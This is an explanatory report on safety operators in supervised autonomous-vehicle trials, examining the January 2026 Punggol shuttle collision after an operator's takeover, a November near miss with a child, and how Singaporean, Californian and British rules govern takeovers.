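# Safety-operator takeover in supervised robotaxi trials: reaction time, false detections and simulated reconstructions

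## What a safety operator does in a robotaxi trial

On 17 January 2026, a self-driving shuttle on a road test in Punggol, Singapore, started to change lanes because it falsely detected an object on the road. The safety officer aboard saw no reason for the lane change and took control, but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the shuttle hit a road divider. In its review, Singapore's Land Transport Authority cited a simulation indicating that the shuttle would likely have completed the lane change safely if the officer had not intervened (LTA, 2026).

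A safety operator is a trained person who rides in a vehicle being tested, watches how it drives and takes control when it seems to be going wrong. The automated driving system ("the system") consists of the sensors, software and controls that drive the vehicle while switched on. Taking control from the system by wheel, pedal or button is called a takeover. Companies and regulators also call the operator a safety officer, test driver, safety driver or safety monitor.

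Companies that develop robotaxis, cars meant to carry passengers with no human driver, usually test them first with an operator aboard. This supervised testing now takes place on a large scale. In California alone, vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

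### The Punggol shuttles

The Punggol vehicles are shuttles with five to eight seats that passengers book for rides on set routes, so they are not robotaxis in the strict sense. LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* (2025) lists three routes of 10 or 12 km with four to seven stops each. Grab, a ride-hailing company, runs two of them with a system from the Chinese firm WeRide. ComfortDelGro, the transport group whose shuttle hit the divider, runs the third with a system from Pony.ai. Both suppliers have deployed their technology abroad in cars as well as shuttles, and Ang (2025), in *ComfortDelGro joins Singapore’s race for autonomous vehicles with new shuttle trials*, calls WeRide a robotaxi firm. A fixed route limits the situations the system has to handle, but the operator's job is the same.

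Each shuttle must first pass a test on a closed circuit. It then enters a familiarisation phase without passengers, in which the system learns the roads and the operators learn how the system behaves. Free rides for residents follow, then a commercial service, and an operator stays aboard throughout. Grab's routes opened to the public on 1 April 2026, while LTA's *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026) still listed ComfortDelGro's route as undergoing familiarisation. From January to September 2026, Singapore's 30 approved automated vehicles, six of them for logistics and utility work, drove about 189,300 km in automated mode. CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* reports no road accidents with injuries or deaths.

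### Driver assistance, supervised trials and driverless service

In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the one that matters for the operator's work. Driver assistance features, at Level 2 and below, may steer and brake but leave a human responsible for the driving. In Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a chart for owners of such cars reads, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged".

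From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, including watching for hazards and responding to them. A Level 3 system may still issue a takeover request, a signal for a human in the car to drive, which SAE International has called a "request to intervene". Robotaxis are designed as Level 4 systems, which must bring themselves to a safe state without human help when something fails, though only within the area and conditions they were built for.

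In a supervised trial, a human sits behind the wheel of a vehicle designed to drive without one. To an onlooker this looks like driver assistance, but the SAE standard separates the two by the roles the design gives the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while an operator supervises it. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers road tests of such prototypes separately and expressly excludes Levels 1 and 2. For the operator, the practical difference is in the warning, since many takeovers in trials happen without a takeover request, based on what the operator sees through the windscreen.

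Driverless service has no one in the driver's seat. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 3,000 vehicles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

### The operator's seat and controls

The operator sits in the driver's seat with ordinary controls. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry programme linked to SAE, defines the operator as someone who can respond to unexpected behaviour with the brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector. It gives the operator the duties of anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs.

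While the system drives, the operator touches none of these controls. *Inside Punggol's Autonomous Shuttle Trial* (2026), a report by LKYCIC, a Singapore research centre on cities, describes its researchers' ride on a Grab shuttle, during which the operator kept both hands below the wheel at speeds of up to about 50 km/h. The operator spends most of a shift observing. The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* follows Sherman Seng, a ComfortDelGro operator, who drives the shuttle manually to its starting point each morning and then notes mistakes such as abrupt braking, sharp turns and hesitation in giving way to oncoming traffic. Engineers use his notes to improve the system.

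These two parts of the job can conflict, because operators observing the system learn most by letting it finish what it has started, but guarding against danger sometimes requires them to intervene sooner. The driving position also takes practice. Sarah Ahmad, who supervises operators at Grab, told the newspaper that she had to get used to driving from the left side of the vehicle, in a country where drivers normally sit on the right.

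A takeover needs very little force but has a large effect. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines remote driving, in which a safety driver in the car could override a human driver at a distant console by pressing either pedal or moving the steering wheel. In Punggol, the officer's intervention switched the shuttle out of autonomous mode altogether, leaving the officer with the entire driving task in the middle of a lane change.

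Engineers count takeovers as a type of disengagement, a word with two meanings. California's testing rules limit it to technology failures and moments when safety requires the human to take control. In everyday use it covers any switch from automated to manual driving, by anyone and for any reason, including a rest break or the end of a test. AVSC stopped using the word because it is ambiguous. Waymo's engineers use the broad sense in Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which has the advantage of applying whether or not anything went wrong.

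People often disengage the automation when nothing has gone wrong. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance and found that the reactions of passengers and other road users could make drivers uncomfortable or embarrassed enough to switch it off. Those drivers were private owners rather than trained operators, but operators also deal with passengers and impatient traffic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects the disengagement rate as a measure of safety because it leaves out whether the human reacts quickly and correctly, which also affects safety in a trial.

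### Help from a distance

Driverless services also have human helpers, but they work in an office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who respond to specific requests from the system, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch any vehicle continuously. About 70 are on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 vehicles, which would be far too few to supervise the vehicles as a safety operator does.

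*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on questions his staff asked seven companies about their remote workers. These workers generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, though Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way connection delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds, before the remote worker has begun to react. That delay hardly matters for a question about a blocked street, but it matters a great deal in a swerve, when only someone aboard can help.

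Remote advice can also be wrong. US crash investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An onboard operator's mistake takes effect more directly because the system cannot reject a takeover.

Singapore already has the beginnings of both arrangements. A ComfortDelGro manager oversees five vehicles and 12 onboard operators from a control centre, and Ahmad has qualified to manage several vehicles remotely, in preparation for when they run without an onboard operator.

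### Four combinations of system and operator

What happens at any moment of a supervised trial depends on whether the system would have driven safely and lawfully on its own and whether the operator stepped in.

| | Operator leaves the system alone | Operator takes over |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Rightly left alone | Needless takeover |
| System wrong | Missed takeover | Needed takeover |

"Right" and "wrong" here describe how the vehicle drives, not what it detects. In a false detection, the system registers an obstacle that does not exist or is not in the vehicle's way, but it may still respond with a safe manoeuvre. If the simulation of the January collision is correct, the shuttle made a detection error but drove acceptably, and the operator took over needlessly.

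Most driving in a trial belongs in the first cell, though collisions can still happen there. On 2 August 2026, a ComfortDelGro shuttle leaving a pick-up point in Punggol slowed smoothly to check for oncoming traffic, and its operator had nothing to correct. A car behind ran into it and left minor scratches. Police and LTA found the shuttle not at fault.

Schwall and colleagues give a harmless example of a needless takeover. A car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing. The operator judges that the pedestrian will not cross, takes over and resumes the earlier speed. The car had slowed only as a precaution, and the takeover saved a few seconds.

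The consequences of a missed takeover can be just as mild. On 31 October a ComfortDelGro shuttle with passengers stopped behind a motorcycle inside a yellow box, a marked area that traffic has to keep clear. CNA reports that the operator promptly flagged the matter, but the shuttle stayed there until the signal changed. A missed takeover is more dangerous when it involves a missed hazard, a real danger that the system fails to detect or respond to, and the operator has stopped expecting one. AVSC warns that the role becomes harder as the technology improves, because operators must stay vigilant for longer between errors.

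The LKYCIC researchers were riding in a shuttle when they saw another shuttle's operator have to take over. The other shuttle tried to enter a narrow passage near Punggol Plaza as theirs was coming out, and the two blocked each other until the operator took manual control and steered it away.

An operator must choose a column of the table without knowing which row applies. The row may remain unknown afterwards, because a takeover prevents the behaviour that would have revealed it. Investigators therefore use counterfactual simulation, a computer reconstruction of what would have happened if one thing had been different, in this case the takeover. It usually needs a road-user model, which predicts how other drivers, riders and pedestrians would have reacted. In the example of the cautious car, the operator resumed speed, so the driver behind never braked. A simulation that replays that driver's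 recorded path against a slowing car may produce a rear-end collision that a real driver would have avoided by braking.

### How a takeover can add risk

Takeovers prevent collisions. Waymo's vehicles drove 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and Schwall and colleagues identified 29 takeovers that, according to their simulations, prevented contact between the vehicle and another road user. More than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact. But that percentage includes every routine switch to manual driving, so it doesn't measure how often operators' safety concerns are unfounded.

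The added risk comes from the change of driver. The operator, whose hands were resting below the wheel, takes over at a speed and position that the automated system planned, perhaps partway through a turn. A shuttle at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second. The operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do, and steer or brake within a time budget, which runs from the first sign that a takeover is needed to the last moment at which it can still prevent a collision. A needless takeover can also create a deadline. After the Punggol officer interrupted the lane change, someone had to steer the shuttle clear of the divider.

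Operators also decide with less information than the system has. From the driver's seat, a lane change caused by a false detection looks like a lane change for no reason, and the start of a steering fault might look the same. Operators could often distinguish the two by waiting a second or two, but if there is a fault, waiting would use up the time available to take over.

An operator who brakes hard at a false alarm risks being hit from behind. On 13 August, a Grab vehicle braked as it approached a green light, and two vehicles following it had to brake as well. The two collisions that LTA listed for the third quarter of 2026 were both rear-end impacts on vehicles that were slowing or stopping. It can also be unclear whether the operator or the system is driving, so AVSC wants operators trained to recognise whether the system is engaged.

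A takeover is worth its risk only if the system is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an uncorrected system error ends in a collision half the time, that a correct system left alone never has a collision, and that a takeover at this spot ends in one 1% of the time. Taking over is then safer whenever the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 2%. If 10% of takeovers end in a collision, the threshold rises to 20%. In general, taking over lowers the risk when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the system is wrong, *h* is the chance that an uncorrected error ends in a collision, and *c* is the chance that a takeover ends in one.

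"If in doubt, take over" is therefore good advice on a straight, empty road, where *c* is close to zero, but much weaker advice halfway through a swerve beside a concrete divider. Practice at the wheel can lower *c*, but to estimate *p* better, operators have to know which odd-looking manoeuvres are normal for this particular system. Singapore's Ministry of Transport says in *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026) that one purpose of the familiarisation phase is to give operators practical experience of how the vehicles respond. The shuttle that hit the divider was still in that phase.

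## What trial rules tell operators to do

Singapore, California and Britain all expect a supervised trial to have someone who can take control from the system. Their rules differ on who that person may be and how much a company must do to prepare them. All three largely leave the operator to judge whether an odd manoeuvre calls for a takeover.

### How binding the rules are

In Singapore, the Ministry of Transport's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* prohibit trials on roads without LTA's permission. LTA may make an operator a condition of that permission, but the Rules do not require one, and LTA can set different conditions for different vehicles. For the Punggol shuttles, LTA requires an operator at every stage on public roads, including the early runs when the companies map the route and calibrate the sensors.

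The Rules belong to a regulatory sandbox, a temporary regime that allows trials while the government works out permanent law. It began in August 2017 for five years, and LTA announced a five-year extension in *Amendments to the RTA*. According to the ministry's *Media Factsheet* (2026), a Bill introduced on 8 September 2026 extends it again, to 31 December 2028, so that current deployments can continue until fuller legislation is ready. Parliament passed the Bill on 7 October, according to CNA's *Parliament passes law banning online sales and ads*, and the government aims to introduce a dedicated law in about a year. The minister appoints the date the extension takes effect, under the opening clause of the *Land Transport and Related Matters (No. 2) Bill* (2026).

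In the debate, the MP Hazlina Abdul Halim called for incidents and near misses from trials to be published regularly, and asked what would make the authorities pause a deployment. Baey Yam Keng, the minister of state for transport, replied that the government was studying how to share key safety information with the public.

California regulates in much more detail. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. The part on trials, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a company to test under controlled conditions before it uses public roads. The company must then drive at least 50,000 miles with an operator before it can apply to test ordinary cars without one. A company with only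 a testing permit cannot charge members of the public for rides, whereas Singapore plans a paid service with operators still aboard.

Trials in Britain need no permit. The law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) is guidance and creates no new legal duties, but a court may consider a company's failure to follow it. The department revised the code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the update notes in *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). The details here come from the November 2023 version, and the current wording may differ.

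### Who may be an operator

The Singapore Rules call for a "qualified" person without defining the word, while California sets detailed criteria. A test driver there must have held a licence for the previous three years with no more than one penalty point, and must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone. Anyone convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the previous ten years is ineligible. Each test driver also needs a state permit, and the company must immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions.

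Britain's 2023 code requires safety operators to hold a licence for the type of vehicle on trial, even if the system does all the driving. It strongly recommends several years' experience with such vehicles and advises companies not to use people whose driving history suggests a risk to the public.

California requires operators to receive behind-the-wheel instruction from someone experienced with the company's system, defensive driving practice that includes recovering from hazardous situations, and teaching that matches their experience to the maturity of the technology. The regulations set no minimum length for this training. A company must send the department an outline of its course and submit a new version within ten business days of any material change.

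The British code makes companies responsible for their operators' competence and singles out practice in switching between manual and automated driving as particularly important. *PAS 1884* (2021), from the British standards body BSI, gives more detailed guidance on selecting operators, testing their skills and providing refresher training. CiTTi Magazine's *UK public positive about self-driving vehicles, BSI finds* reports that the training covers hazards, safety protocols and the conditions the vehicle is designed for.

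Singapore's companies run their own courses. ComfortDelGro's operators train hands-on for three weeks in Guangzhou, China, before they work in Punggol, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. Sarah Ahmad's training at Grab took a month and covered the technology, checking the vehicle's condition and taking control manually. Operators also try new versions of the system on a test vehicle before passenger shuttles get them. This matters for takeovers because an update can change which odd-looking manoeuvres are normal.

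Training abroad cannot fully prepare operators for the left-hand driving seat, which CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) also lists among the job's demands. The seat is nearer the middle of the road in Guangzhou, where traffic keeps to the right, but next to the kerb in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Operators in Singapore therefore have to judge the gap to traffic and barriers on the right from the far side of the vehicle. They can learn the controls in Guangzhou, but they have to practise with this view on Singapore's roads.

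### Attention, hands and hours

California changed its wording on test drivers' attention in 2026. The earlier text, *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers* (2024) in the California Code of Regulations, required a test driver to be either in physical control of the vehicle or actively monitoring it and able to take control immediately. The new text replaces physical control with "situational awareness" of the system and the vehicle in relation to their surroundings. Under the definition of a test driver elsewhere in the regulations, the person is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take control at any time. Without that definition, the new clause would seem to accept an operator who was aware of the situation but unable to act.

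Under the British code, operators should watch the road and the vehicle's systems, and keep looking where a driver normally would. Companies should monitor whether operators are paying attention, especially just before a change of control.

None of the three sets of rules specifies where operators should keep their hands. In Singapore, operators keep their hands off the wheel, which Ahmad told The Straits Times took some getting used to. This practice has a plausible safety reason, since an accidental touch could switch the automation off, but an operator whose hands are in their lap needs extra time to reach the wheel.

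A safety operator's job is similar to a driving instructor's. Both have to let small mistakes pass while being ready to stop a dangerous one. But an instructor can ask a learner why they are changing lanes, or tell them to stay in their lane, while an operator who wants to stop a lane change usually has to take over the driving.

Passengers also demand an operator's attention. Sherman Seng, the ComfortDelGro operator, has had to deal with a family who insisted on bringing a small child aboard without a booster seat. His day starts at about 8 am with vehicle checks, cleaning and a briefing. Passenger rides begin at 9.30 am, and his shift usually ends at about 6.30 pm. He found the long hours of sitting difficult at first, and now gets up to stretch every two hours.

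The 2017 Rules set no limit on such a shift, although LTA could impose one as a condition. California applies truck drivers' limits on working hours to test drivers of heavy goods vehicles, but its test-driver rules set none for cars. Companies there must assess fatigue among remote drivers, but the test-driver sections do not require the same for the person in the driver's seat. Under Britain's code, companies should have procedures against fatigue. The code suggests daily limits and a back-up operator but gives no number of hours.

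### What triggers a takeover

| Rules | Words on taking control | Who can add detail |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2017 | "take over operation of the vehicle if necessary" | LTA, in the conditions for each trial |
| California, 2026 | "capable of taking over active physical control of the vehicle at any time" | The company, in its training course |
| Britain, 2023 | "ready and able to over-ride automated operation if necessary" | The company, in its training and safety case |

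None of these phrases requires operators to intervene whenever they are in doubt or lists the events that call for a takeover. California's wording describes an ability but not when to use it. Elsewhere, the state's regulations have the test driver take over "as needed", which is no more specific than "if necessary".

"Necessary" can mean that a takeover looked necessary from the driver's seat or that it turned out to be necessary. The Punggol officer's takeover in January could reasonably count as necessary in the first sense, but not in the second if LTA's simulation is correct. The first sense is more workable as an instruction because operators can act only on what they know at the time.

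British guidance tends to favour early intervention. Under the 2023 code, operators should anticipate the need to intervene and be ready to resume control "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand". BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) covers the safety case, a company's documented argument that its trial is safe. The company has to show that operators can override the system when required, including in "emergency scenarios and proactive takeovers". A proactive takeover is presumably one made before an emergency develops. This comes close to permitting operators to take over when in doubt, but does not specify how strong the doubt should be.

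California comes closest to defining triggers for takeover. It defines a "fallback" as the response when a fault stops the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. A failed sensor might be such a fault, and thick fog might count as leaving those conditions if the system was not built for it. The Punggol lane change is harder to classify because a false detection is an error but does not necessarily stop the system from driving reliably. An operator may also be unable to tell from the driver's seat whether the definition applies.

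SAE International's J3018 guidance for road-testing prototypes calls the person in the vehicle an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The term more obviously describes someone who steps in after a failure than someone who only suspects that one has begun.

Singapore's standard is similarly broad. Operators must be ready to take control in case of a system malfunction or a dangerous situation, according to The Straits Times. An unexplained lane change may or may not count as one of these.

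Regulators have a good reason to avoid a fixed list. No list could cover every danger on a public road, and operators who treated one as complete might fail to respond to a hazard it omitted. Software changes could also make it out of date. But operators cannot rehearse a broad instruction such as "if necessary" in the way they can rehearse a response to a particular warning or vehicle movement. Broad wording also gives investigators little to measure a takeover against. Companies can fill this gap through training, which under the British code should cover the situations in which an operator may need to intervene.

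### Who is responsible after a takeover

In California, an operator who takes physical control of a vehicle from the autonomous system becomes its legal driver. Police can issue the manufacturer a notice of an alleged traffic violation that occurs while the system is driving. The operator must still obey traffic law in both modes unless safety requires breaking it. An operator could therefore cross a solid line to avoid a collision.

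A takeover shifts less responsibility under the British code, because the operator is already responsible for the vehicle's safe operation in automated mode as well as manual. The organisers also remain responsible for running the trial safely, and following the code does not protect them from liability. The code has no rule for dividing the blame if a system error and a poor takeover both contribute to a crash.

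In *Opening Speech by Second Minister for Transport Ng Chee Meng*, Ng told Singapore's Parliament that the government could make rules exempting operators and companies from laws that hold a human driver responsible. The 2017 Rules make little use of this power. Their exemptions apply to unregistered vehicles and concern matters such as vehicle tax, so an operator who is driving manually appears to remain subject to the ordinary law on careless driving. The company has a separate duty to keep the system functioning properly so that it causes no harm, and can be fined up to S$2,000 if it fails.

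Companies must also be able to pay claims. California requires US$5 million in insurance or another form of security. Singapore requires liability insurance, but may accept a deposit of at least S$1.5 million from a company that has tried and failed to get it. These requirements help injured people recover damages but do not determine whether the operator drove badly.

### Takeovers in the middle of a manoeuvre

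The rules do not specify what an operator should do after interrupting a manoeuvre. An operator who takes over halfway through a lane change could complete it, return to the original lane or stop. California's definition of a fallback allows the person to continue driving or bring the vehicle to a stable stop, but gives no guidance on which to choose. Stopping during a lane change could leave the vehicle across two lanes, although stopping is usually the cautious choice.

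The rules also do not explain how far an operator is responsible for a speed and position that the system chose. Under California's definitions, the vehicle changes from autonomous to conventional mode with no transition period. An operator can thus become the driver a second before the vehicle reaches a divider, and the text does not allow for the time needed to understand the situation.

The British code addresses changes of control, mainly those the system requests. The system should give the operator enough notice, and if the operator does not respond, the vehicle should as far as possible bring itself to a safe state. The code has no matching provision for an operator who takes over without a request and then cannot finish the manoeuvre. Under the code, companies should also let operators regain control quickly and easily, which helps in an emergency but also makes it easy to interrupt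 a manoeuvre that was going well.

Investigators depend on the vehicle's records to work out what happened in those seconds. Singapore requires location and speed readings at least twice a second, along with sensor data, a log of the type of each override, and video showing the person in the vehicle and the steering wheel. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about seven metres between two such readings. The British code recommends ten readings a second, or one every 1.4 metres at that speed. It also recommends recording steering and braking commands and the time of any intervention. It suggests 50 readings a second from 30 seconds before an incident to 15 seconds after.

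Regulators may never learn of takeovers that end safely. Singapore's Rules require companies to report malfunctions and any accident that causes injury or damage. A needless takeover halfway through a lane change may involve neither if the operator avoids a collision. The takeover would still be in the vehicle's log, which the company must keep for at least three years and give to LTA on request.

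## Two takeovers in Singapore in 2026

LTA has given official accounts of two takeovers in Punggol in 2026. In January an operator interrupted a shuttle's lane change, and the shuttle hit a divider. LTA used a simulation to support its finding that the lane change would probably have ended safely without the takeover. In November an operator took over as a vehicle was braking for a child, and the vehicle missed her. LTA was still reviewing that near miss in early December.

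### Edgedale Plains, 17 January

The collision happened at about 3.10 pm on a Saturday on Edgedale Plains, a road in a residential part of Punggol. The shuttle was on a routine mapping and familiarisation run, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro self-driving vehicle collides with road divider in Punggol; no one injured* (2026). ComfortDelGro had begun testing there on 15 December 2025, so its operators had at most a month's experience with the system on Punggol's roads.

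LTA published the fullest account twelve days later. After the detection, the shuttle began moving into the adjacent lane as a precaution. The operator saw no obvious reason for the lane change and took control, which ended automated mode. The operator then had to finish a manoeuvre the system had planned and begun, with too little time to avoid the divider.

According to a photo caption in Malay Mail (2026), the damage was on the right side of the front bumper. If the operator was in the left-hand driving seat, the divider was on the far side of the car, where gaps are harder to judge. LTA does not mention the seat in its account, so it is only a guess that this contributed to the collision.

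MS News' *Autonomous shuttle vehicle gets into accident in Punggol, no injuries reported* (2026) describes two photographs. One shows the shuttle parked beside a multi-storey car park, apparently on a housing estate's internal driveway, and the other shows a similar shuttle being towed several kilometres away. Neither shows the lane, the divider or whatever the system detected.

### Whether the shuttle asked for help

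ComfortDelGro did not mention a lane change in its first statement. The Independent Singapore's *How safe are self-driving cars?* (2026) quotes the company telling CNA that the vehicle "detected a small object on the road and responded accordingly". The shuttle then hit the divider while the operator was taking over the steering. The quoted words do not mention a takeover request.

Some accounts nevertheless say that the shuttle prompted its operator to take over. Malay Mail, crediting CNA, wrote that the shuttle had detected the object and "prompted its human safety operator to intervene". The vague phrase "responded accordingly" may explain this, since a reader who did not know about the lane change could easily take the response to be a call for help.

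The mistake has since entered a database of reports of harm involving AI, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Self-Driving Shuttle Collides with Road Divider During Human Takeover in Singapore* (2026) has an AI-generated summary in which the system requests human intervention.

According to LTA, the operator saw the lane change and had to decide alone whether a human needed to drive. A takeover request would have settled that question, so its absence matters when the case is used as evidence about takeovers.

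### An object that "was not on the road"

ComfortDelGro mentioned a small object on the road, while LTA concluded that the system had detected an object "that was not on the road". Both statements may rest on the same data. ComfortDelGro made its statement within a day of the collision and may have been repeating what the system had registered, before anyone had checked it against the sensor recordings.

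LTA's phrase is ambiguous. The system may have mistaken a pattern in the sensor data for an object, or there may have been a real object near the road, perhaps on the pavement or the divider, which the system wrongly placed in the shuttle's path. Both would be false detections, since the shuttle's lane was clear. In June, The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro serves over 1,500 riders in Punggol autonomous vehicle trial* described the shuttle as responding to "what it thought was an object on the road", which fits both readings.

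If the object was a phantom, engineers would suspect the sensors or the software that interprets their data. A misplaced object could also come from an error in the map or in the shuttle's estimate of its own position, which would be less surprising in a vehicle still on mapping runs. The difference might also have mattered to the operator, who would have had a chance of guessing why the shuttle was moving over if there was a visible object, such as a box on the verge.

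LTA said the system "correctly" moved into the adjacent lane. This assesses the response and takes the detection as given. A vehicle that registers an obstacle ahead should go round it if the next lane is free, but the lane change was still unnecessary. Such manoeuvres use space that other drivers may want and give the operator a strange movement to interpret.

### The simulation and the question of cause

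The central finding is that, without manual intervention, the shuttle "would likely have completed the manoeuvre safely and resumed its intended course". LTA attributed this finding to a simulation of the incident but did not say how likely a safe outcome was. "Likely" could mean that most of many simulated runs ended safely, or that a single run did and the reviewers were fairly confident in it.

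The Straits Times' *Punggol self-driving vehicle’s collision due to human intervention* omitted the hedge and reported that the vehicle "would have completed its manoeuvre safely". It also reported that the operator had caused the collision. LTA came close to saying this when it said that the collision resulted from the operator's inability to finish the manoeuvre in time, but it did not call the takeover an error.

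If the simulation is right, the collision would not have happened without the takeover. LTA's account implies that it would not have happened without the false detection either, because the shuttle would have stayed in its lane and the operator would have had no manoeuvre to interrupt. This second conclusion hardly depends on the simulation. The newspaper's headline emphasizes the operator's role, but the system's error was equally necessary for the collision.

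Checking the simulation, or comparing the case with experiments on takeovers, would require details that neither LTA nor ComfortDelGro published.

| Stage | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An object "not on the road" | What it was, if anything, and how far ahead |
| Lane change | Into the adjacent lane, as a precaution | Direction, speed, starting time and nearby traffic |
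| Takeover | By steering, after the operator saw no obvious reason for the lane change | How long the operator watched first, and how far across the shuttle was |
| Collision | Minor, with a road divider | Time since the takeover, any braking, and whether the operator was trying to finish the lane change or go back |
| Simulation | A safe lane change was "likely" | Method, assumptions, number of runs and who ran it |

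LTA probably has most of the missing facts about the drive in the records that the trial rules require. Knowing the speed alone would make it much easier to judge how hard the takeover was. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would have covered less than half as much ground in each second after the operator took control as at 50 km/h. An operator with two seconds to act at 20 km/h might reasonably have been expected to avoid the divider, while one with half a second at 50 km/h would have had almost no chance.

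Nobody has said who ran the simulation. Engineers would normally reproduce what the system would have done next by running its software on the recorded data. Pony.ai supplies that software, so it probably helped, although LTA named only itself and ComfortDelGro as reviewers. Pony.ai would benefit from a result that favours its system. ComfortDelGro's interests are more mixed, because it employs the operator but also wants to run a service with Pony.ai's vehicles. The result may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it without the method.

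### Revised procedures and questions in Parliament

ComfortDelGro's shuttles stopped automated driving from 18 January until 30 January. During the pause, LTA and the company reviewed their procedures for switching between automated and manual driving, and for when an operator should intervene. They did not publish the new wording. The new procedures may require operators to wait longer before taking over, or to finish a lane change once they have interrupted it, and these changes would have quite different effects on safety.

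ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (April 2026) describes the operators' training but does not mention the collision. Operators train on the road with qualified supervisors aboard. The company also reviews video from inside the cabin and provides refresher courses. These reviews could help teach operators about takeovers, because an instructor can go through a decision with the person who made it.

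As an example of odd behaviour for operators to record, the company describes a shuttle that approaches a junction so cautiously that it disrupts traffic. An operator has plenty of time to see that this isn't dangerous, but has perhaps a second or two during an unexplained lane change to decide whether to record it or stop it.

Operators may already have had written instructions on this point before the collision. Singapore's Ministry of Transport told Parliament on 12 February that companies must submit plans covering the operator's role and the conditions that require a manual takeover or emergency braking. LTA assesses the plans with CETRAN, a test centre for automated vehicles at Nanyang Technological University, before it authorises vehicles for public roads. If ComfortDelGro's plan required operators to take over whenever the shuttle changed lanes for no visible reason, the officer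 followed it and the fault lay in the plan, but if it required them to let the shuttle complete such manoeuvres, the officer departed from it. The ministry's reply does not include any company's plan.

Fadli Fawzi, a Member of Parliament (MP), asked the government whether human error during the takeover or the vehicle's response had caused the accident. The Ministry of Transport's answer, *Investigation Findings of Accident Involving Autonomous Vehicle on 17 January 2026* (2026), only refers to the reply to another question from the same sitting. Another MP, Poh Li San, asked that day how LTA would manage the trial's teething problems. In the ministry's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), the acting minister, Jeffrey Siow, stressed the value of the familiarisation phase and pointed to LTA's news release.

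A week later, Melvin Yong asked whether investigators had enough training to distinguish system faults from human error, and how the government would protect the workers who supervise these systems. Siow replied, in the Ministry of Transport's *Spotting System Faults in AVs, and Strengthening Investigation and Accountability Frameworks* (2026), that LTA investigates with the traffic police and the companies that run the vehicles. He added that the government was reviewing the rules on accountability with unions and industry, but he did not address the investigators' training.

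Yong's concern about workers is reasonable. Operators may hesitate to take over when they should if they expect blame for doing so unnecessarily, and the public account of the January incident gives them some reason to expect it. On the day LTA released its finding, the National Transport Workers' Union and two associations of taxi and private-hire drivers called on companies to give staff enough time to become familiar with the systems they operate, The Straits Times reported.

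### Punggol Field Walk, 5 November

The second takeover happened near the site of the first. At about 8.11 am on 5 November, a Grab vehicle testing a new route for an on-demand service turned left at a junction on Punggol Field Walk while a woman and a girl stood at the pedestrian crossing. The girl stepped off the kerb, and the vehicle braked, steered right and passed in front of her.

LTA has described the order of events in two ways. On 6 November, it said that the vehicle began braking and steering away when the child started to cross, and that the operator "then" took control, continued to brake and steered further from her (Chen, 2026, *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*). According to CNA, LTA said in its quarterly report on 4 December that the operator intervened "at around the same time" as the system, braking and steering more to give the girl extra room.

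Both versions would be fair descriptions if the system began to brake three-tenths of a second before the operator did. But the November wording suggests that the system was already dealing with the danger and the operator reinforced its response. The December wording leaves open whether the system's braking had slowed the vehicle at all before the operator took over. LTA called its data preliminary in November, so the later version may reflect a closer look at the logs.

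Faris Kamsani, a minibus driver behind the vehicle, filmed the near miss. In Stomp's *Autonomous shuttle nearly collides with girl in Punggol, Grab reviewing incident*, he says that the pedestrian light had just turned green. The footage shows the vehicle slowing slightly and carrying on while the girl steps back and the woman reaches out to hold her. Chen describes green lights for both the vehicle and the pedestrians, with the girl halting as the vehicle passes and the vehicle slowing again before driving away. Viewers cannot determine the order of events from the video, because a vehicle slows the same way whether a person or a computer is braking.

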